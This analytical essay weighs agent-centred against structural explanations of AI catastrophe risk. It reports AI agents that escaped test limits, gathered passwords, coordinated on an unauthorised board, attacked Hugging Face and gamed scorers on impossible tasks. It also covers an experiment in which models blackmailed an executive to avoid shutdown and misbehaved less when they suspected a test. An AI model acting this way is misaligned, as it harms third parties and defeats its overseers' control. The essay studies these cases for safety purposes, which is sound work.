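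Instrumental convergence only partly fits the agents' behavior. As the theory predicts, they collected passwords, computer access and other widely useful resources. But some accepted the end of their own run. This doesn't refute the theory, because an agent that expects to fail loses little by stopping, and its copies could carry on. Still, it suggests that people who look only for self-preservation could miss agents that are protecting a shared project.

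California blames OpenAI for the attack, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

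OpenAI's account supports much of the complaint. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests soon resumed. OpenAI also had software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

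Training also mattered, because during a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. As with the models that learned to persuade, rewarding results can make the behaviour that produced them persist.

These explanations are compatible. The complaint calls the attack foreseeable partly because OpenAI's models were known to take deceptive and adversarial actions, so its argument depends partly on the models' behavior. A company is at fault for leaving agents unguarded only if the agents are dangerous. The agents' willingness to attack a third party counts as a misaligned goal because OpenAI would have rejected it. Whether the attack was also structural depends on whether a more careful company would have left the agents unguarded too.

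### Two experiments

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, a controlled experiment on models that act against the people they work for. It gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional business. Each model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In other versions, some models still misbehaved when Anthropic removed either the threat of replacement or the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans.

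Critics object that the story steers the models towards blackmail, since the affair serves no other purpose in it. Anthropic accepted that it had left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting, although whatever made a trial seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

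OpenAI's follow-up to the July attack is closer to real conditions. It measured how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym tasks, with and without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had both. OpenAI designed and ran the experiment itself, and its summary doesn't give the underlying rates. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, outsiders can't tell which of them lowered the rate.

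A 100-fold drop in rule-breaking may also be less reassuring than it sounds when a company runs so many agents. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise break the rules, the drop would still leave ten, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

### Different agents, easier tasks

Swapping one agent for another copy of the same model would have changed little. A different message board had already appeared five hours before the main one, and agents invented some of the same conventions independently. Replacing all the agents with ones that stay within the limits of their task would probably have prevented the attack, so the agents' dispositions mattered by the replacement test. This favours the agent-centred account. Critch's idea of a process that doesn't depend on who carries it out applies to the individual copies but not to the training they shared.

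Another developer might have had the same trouble, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar unauthorised message boards among other companies' agents. If so, the behaviour is common, but it doesn't follow that every company would have left its monitoring off.

For the pressure test, the main pressure on the agents came from impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents would have had no reason to look for help if their tasks had been solvable or if they had been given an acceptable way to give up. The effect of competitive pressure on OpenAI is less clear. A company without rivals might have spent longer investigating the July outage, but large organisations also miss warnings when they have no competitors. After the attack, OpenAI paused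 some of its training to improve security, at significant cost, so competition had not made caution impossible.

OpenAI could still stop the agents once it noticed them, so the case does fairly well on the reversal test. But noticing took time, and after Hugging Face shut them out, agents spent several more days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one group of computers. OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led it to the attack, but according to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Nobody can take back private data that agents have already copied, and agents that hid more carefully would have been harder to stop.

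### Evidence that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could give copies of the research model the same impossible tasks and tell them truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents submitted the flag and stopped, the July attack would look like cheating caused by a false belief. If they kept collecting passwords and helping one another, the score would no longer explain their behaviour, and Cotra's fears would be much better supported.

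It would also help to know which parts of training caused this behaviour. METR has called for root-cause investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI found that cheating rose during one run. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the rewards that encouraged cheating and see whether the agents still organised.

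The structural explanation needs evidence from inside the company. If the lawsuit uncovers internal messages, they may show whether staff left the monitoring off to save time and money or hadn't thought these tests needed it. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would also help, because if they monitored similar tests properly, poor management at OpenAI would explain the missing monitoring better than competition does. OpenAI has told California about 80 incidents involving loss of control and access to outside networks, but Bonta says the company did not provide the details needed to evaluate them, as Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) reports.

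## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much risk each account explains

The table applies the three tests to all nine cases. Some rows have two answers because the case combined two kinds of evidence.

| Case | Replacement test: would different agents change the outcome? | Pressure test: would less competition or looser coupling change it? | Reversal test: could people undo it? | Strength of the evidence |
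|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards and power grids | Hardly: some standard would still win, perhaps a different one | Yes at first, much less once a standard has won | Yes, at very different costs | Good history, but a long dispute over whether QWERTY is worse |
| July 1914 | Probably: other leaders might have kept the peace | Depends on whether Germany wanted war | For a few days, then not on acceptable terms | Rich records, but historians disagree about motives |
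| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Not the fast traders, but a more careful selling program might have prevented it | Probably: prices stopped falling after a five-second pause | Almost entirely | Records of every trade, though late price reports confuse the picture |
| Pricing programs and persuasive models | Pricing: capabilities matter more than goals. Persuasion: the training reward matters | Pricing: only if the programs can't react to each other. Persuasion: a reward is enough without a rival | Easily, if the owner wants to | Strong in simulations, weaker in real markets |
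| Production web | Yes: companies loyal to their owners would avoid most of the ending | Partly: a monopoly would have more time to find the fault | Only with great hardship or a war | A story without data |
| Gradual disempowerment | Most people lose bargaining power anyway, but leaders may not | It would slow down but might still happen | Harder as strikes and revolts lose their force | An argument supported by analogies |
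| Oil states and chatbot conversations | Oil: rulers with different beliefs did much the same. Chatbots: training matters | Oil: governments that need their people's money are more democratic. Chatbots: untested | Oil: sometimes, when the money runs short. Chatbots: yes, if users notice | Large datasets, but uncertain causes |
| Race between AI companies | New leaders joined the race, though some were more cautious | Companies would probably go more slowly | Easiest now | Direct, but only one company has slowed down, and briefly |
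| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes: agents that respected their limits would not have attacked | Solvable tasks would have helped, but the role of competition is unclear | Mostly, except for copied data | Detailed, but the investigators had six days |

### Why some outcomes were reversible

People can stop a process only if they notice it in time and have power over all of it. The Chicago exchange met both conditions in 2010. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July 2026 but did not notice them in time. In 1914 every government could see what was happening, but none could stop the other side's army. Anthropic could delay its own training run but not those of other developers.

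People also need another way to do the work, which the freight company lacked once its planners had left. Keeping that alternative probably matters a great deal for AI, because a company can add an off switch much faster than it can train people to do work that everyone has forgotten how to do.

The cases that fit the structural account best mostly did limited damage. The keyboard case did little harm, and the 2010 crash was over within the hour. Oil is an exception, since it seems to have helped rulers with very different beliefs stay in power for decades. The First World War did far more damage, but it is a poor example of an outcome nobody chose, because some leaders may well have chosen it. The evidence for the agent-centred account is limited in a similar way, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had aims their developer rejected, but people stopped them within weeks.

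### When people say they have no choice

In several cases, people did what they or their defenders had called impossible. Wilhelm II halted the advance into Luxembourg for an evening. Anthropic delayed a training run after years of AI companies saying that nobody could slow down alone.

But a person or company that can act differently may still be unable to change the outcome. Waddell & Reed might have prevented the 2010 crash by selling more slowly, but a typist who learned another keyboard in 1900 would not have changed what offices bought. Anthropic's delay is closer to the typist's case, if forecasters are right about how little time it gains. A company that says it has no choice may therefore have one, but still be right that acting alone would achieve little.

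Competitive pressure can also produce a misaligned agent, as El and Zou's experiment suggests, so the two accounts can describe the same chain of events. But nobody has yet shown that competition produces AI systems that resist being shut down.

### Attempts to divide the risk

In 2024, Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web story, estimated the risk from two routes. He gave a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and go extinct as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control to AI, and are then killed by pollution, shortages or war, most likely between 2040 and 2050. That leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival. Because people have a 65 per cent chance of getting past the first danger, his estimates imply that those who do would face about a 77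 per cent chance (50/65) of dying by the slower route.

These figures add up because Critch assigned the overlapping cases to one category. If people lose control of an AI system and its industries then crowd them out, he counts that as part of the 35 per cent. Someone who blames competitive racing for the system's premature release could move much of the 35 per cent to the structural side without changing any predictions.

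The 50 per cent figure also depends partly on what people want. Critch expects the slow route because he thinks between 1 and 10 per cent of people will knowingly tolerate it, some because they want wealth or power in the meantime and others because they see AI as humanity's rightful successor. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. The AI systems in this scenario may obey their users perfectly, but the outcome might change if different people held power, so the replacement test doesn't give a purely structural result.

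Tom Davidson, by contrast, guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Part of the disagreement is about labels. In Critch's slow route, the people who tolerate the process gain power until they die too, so for many years Davidson would call it power concentration. One participant in an online discussion put about 40 per cent on gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy combined, and about 10 per cent on a direct takeover by scheming AI after safety measures. Comparing that 40 per cent with Davidson's guess would require knowing how much of it is power concentration.

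In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, gave a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He argued that people could lose control even if researchers solve alignment. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent covers only the risk from power-seeking AI, and only until 2070. The two men may disagree considerably, but they are also estimating the chances of different events.

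### What surveys add

The survey that divides the risk most directly is now six years old. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. In the survey, published in 2021, respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. On average they gave 16 per cent to a single hostile system that takes over the world, 16 per cent to many systems that training had accidentally taught to seek influence, and 18 per cent to systems that pursue easily measured goals while people slowly lose influence. War and deliberate misuse each received between 15 and 18 per cent, and other scenarios 25 per cent. The averages add up to more than 100 per cent, probably because respondents were told to skip scenarios they had thought about for less than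 an hour.

The slow scenario with easily measured goals is Paul Christiano's 2019 story. The agent-centred account covers about half of the total if this story counts as a failure of alignment, as Christiano intended, and about a third if it counts as structural. The researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

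Later surveys have mostly asked about the total risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question before anyone had spoken. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25 per cent for the period up to 2100. Much of this variation probably comes from who chose to attend.

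The February survey also asked where the field should put more effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, but they may have thought it already received more attention, so this doesn't show that they considered it the smaller risk. A critic objected that the organisers had recommended essays promoting work on preventing human power grabs. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

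Interviews give a rough idea of how opinion varies. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from the GPT-4 period, the most common story of disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI, though some researchers emphasised inequality, instability and collapsing institutions. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17 interviews. Power concentration and the loss of human jobs or relevance each came up in six. AI development that outpaces human understanding or control fits the structural account, but it would also make a misaligned system harder to catch.

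The best recent figures on separate risks come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For only the risks they knew about, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. They made each estimate twice, first assuming that companies and governments add no new precautions, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

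| Risk | Without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |

The risks from competition and misaligned goals can overlap, so we can't conclude that each explains about half of the danger. Saeri and colleagues define the competition risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. If a company in such a race released a misaligned system, the disaster could belong in both rows. Saeri and colleagues also warn that they did not ask how likely several catastrophes were to happen together, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

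The threshold is also far below a permanent loss of control, since one very expensive cyberattack could meet it. Five years is a short time for gradual disempowerment, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts find sudden harms easier to picture than slow social change. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. The experts expected precautions to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about two fifths. Each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be, so this is weak evidence about any particular policy.

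### An example with invented numbers

Even perfect estimates would not have to divide the risk into shares that add up. Suppose we somehow knew the chance of a catastrophe in four possible worlds:

| | AI systems with aligned goals | AI systems with misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Weak competitive pressure | 1% | 10% |
| Strong competitive pressure | 5% | 40% |

Suppose also that we live in the world with both problems, where the risk is 40 per cent. Fixing only the goals would lower it by 35 percentage points, to 5 per cent. Fixing only the competition would lower it by 30 points, to 10 per cent. These reductions add up to 65 points, but fixing both problems would lower the risk by only 39 points, to 1 per cent.

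Starting from a risk of 1 per cent, competition alone adds 4 percentage points and misaligned goals alone add 9. The other 26 points appear only when both problems occur together. Fixing either problem would remove those 26 points, so defenders of either account can claim them. This is why the two accounts' shares of the risk overlap.

One way to divide them fairly is to average over the order in which people fix the problems. If they fix the goals first, the goals account for 35 points and competition for the remaining 4. If they fix competition first, it accounts for 30 and the goals for 9. The averages are:

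goals: (35 + 9) / 2 = 22 points

competition: (30 + 4) / 2 = 17 points

These do add up to 39. Economists call this kind of average a Shapley value and use it to divide the profits of a joint project. It is a reasonable way to divide credit or blame, but a poor guide to what to do next. Once somebody has fixed the goals, for example, fixing competition lowers the risk by only 4 points, not 17.

What people should do next also depends on their chance of success. If an attempt to fix the goals has an even chance of working, it lowers the expected risk from 40 to 22.5 per cent. A similar attempt on competition lowers it to 25 per cent. Trying both, with independent chances of success, lowers it to

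(1 + 5 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 14 per cent

So two uncertain efforts are worth having even though one complete success would make the other much less important.

The experiments on persuasion suggest that the two problems are linked, although the example treats them as independent. Suppose that easing competition early enough also gives developers an even chance of avoiding the misaligned goals. The risk would then fall from 40 per cent to 5.5 per cent, halfway between 10 and 1. This fall of 34.5 points is almost as large as the fall from fixing the goals directly. If the systems have already finished training, the same policy lowers the risk by only 30 points.

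Studying each pathway to disaster separately can miss these effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate pathways, which helps find safeguards for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that blocking one pathway may leave others open and that pathways can share weaknesses. It gives no overall probability.

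### What each account recommends

Someone who accepts the agent-centred account will mainly want better training, better tests and stronger containment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends looking for early signs of danger, such as systems that can copy themselves without help or that resist shutdown, but tests for such signs would not flag the obedient freight system.

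The structural account recommends changing the conditions in which people use AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that competition policy, labour protections and international coordination may be needed alongside safeguards on the models. Chin and colleagues summarise the gradual disempowerment paper's remedies as measuring how much influence people are losing, keeping AI from gaining too much, and strengthening people's influence.

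Critch wants governments to require human involvement in industry. He also wants to build up businesses that serve people and that machines don't need, such as health care and farming, because their owners would have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. He has started a healthcare company, so he has a financial interest in the idea, though he says the argument led him to the business. These measures would not stop a misaligned system that was already copying itself to rented servers.

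A remedy for one problem can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that whoever controls a very powerful aligned AI could dominate everyone else. If this danger raised the risk from aligned systems under strong competition from 5 to 15 per cent in the invented example, fixing the goals would remove only 25 percentage points of risk, less than the 30 removed by fixing competition. Structural remedies also carry risks. If only the careful companies slow down, a careless one may take the lead. A law reserving important decisions for people would be a mistake wherever Davidson is right that aligned AI would decide better.

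*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concludes that the evidence is too weak for governments to rely on probabilities alone. One sensible response is to start with measures that would help under either account.

Compulsory monitoring and outside inspection can expose a system that breaks its instructions, and they also let companies check that their rivals are keeping to an agreement. OpenAI says monitoring would have caught the July attack early. But inspectors need enough access to find problems, and a company may fear that they will leak its secrets.

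Organisations can also keep the ability to work without AI. The freight company could have kept a few planners and had them run one region by hand for a week every year. The directors could then shut the system down and still deliver goods if it began working against them, or take decisions back without losing the whole business if it kept following instructions. The exercise would also show them how dependent they had become, which is hard to judge while everything works. It would cost money every year, so the company might drop it unless its competitors had to do the same.

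A compulsory wait before companies use a new model for AI research, as Amodei proposes, would give them time to look for misaligned goals and everyone else time to catch up. Governments would have to check that no company was using a new model early. A company could most easily hide early use inside its own research, where outsiders see the least.
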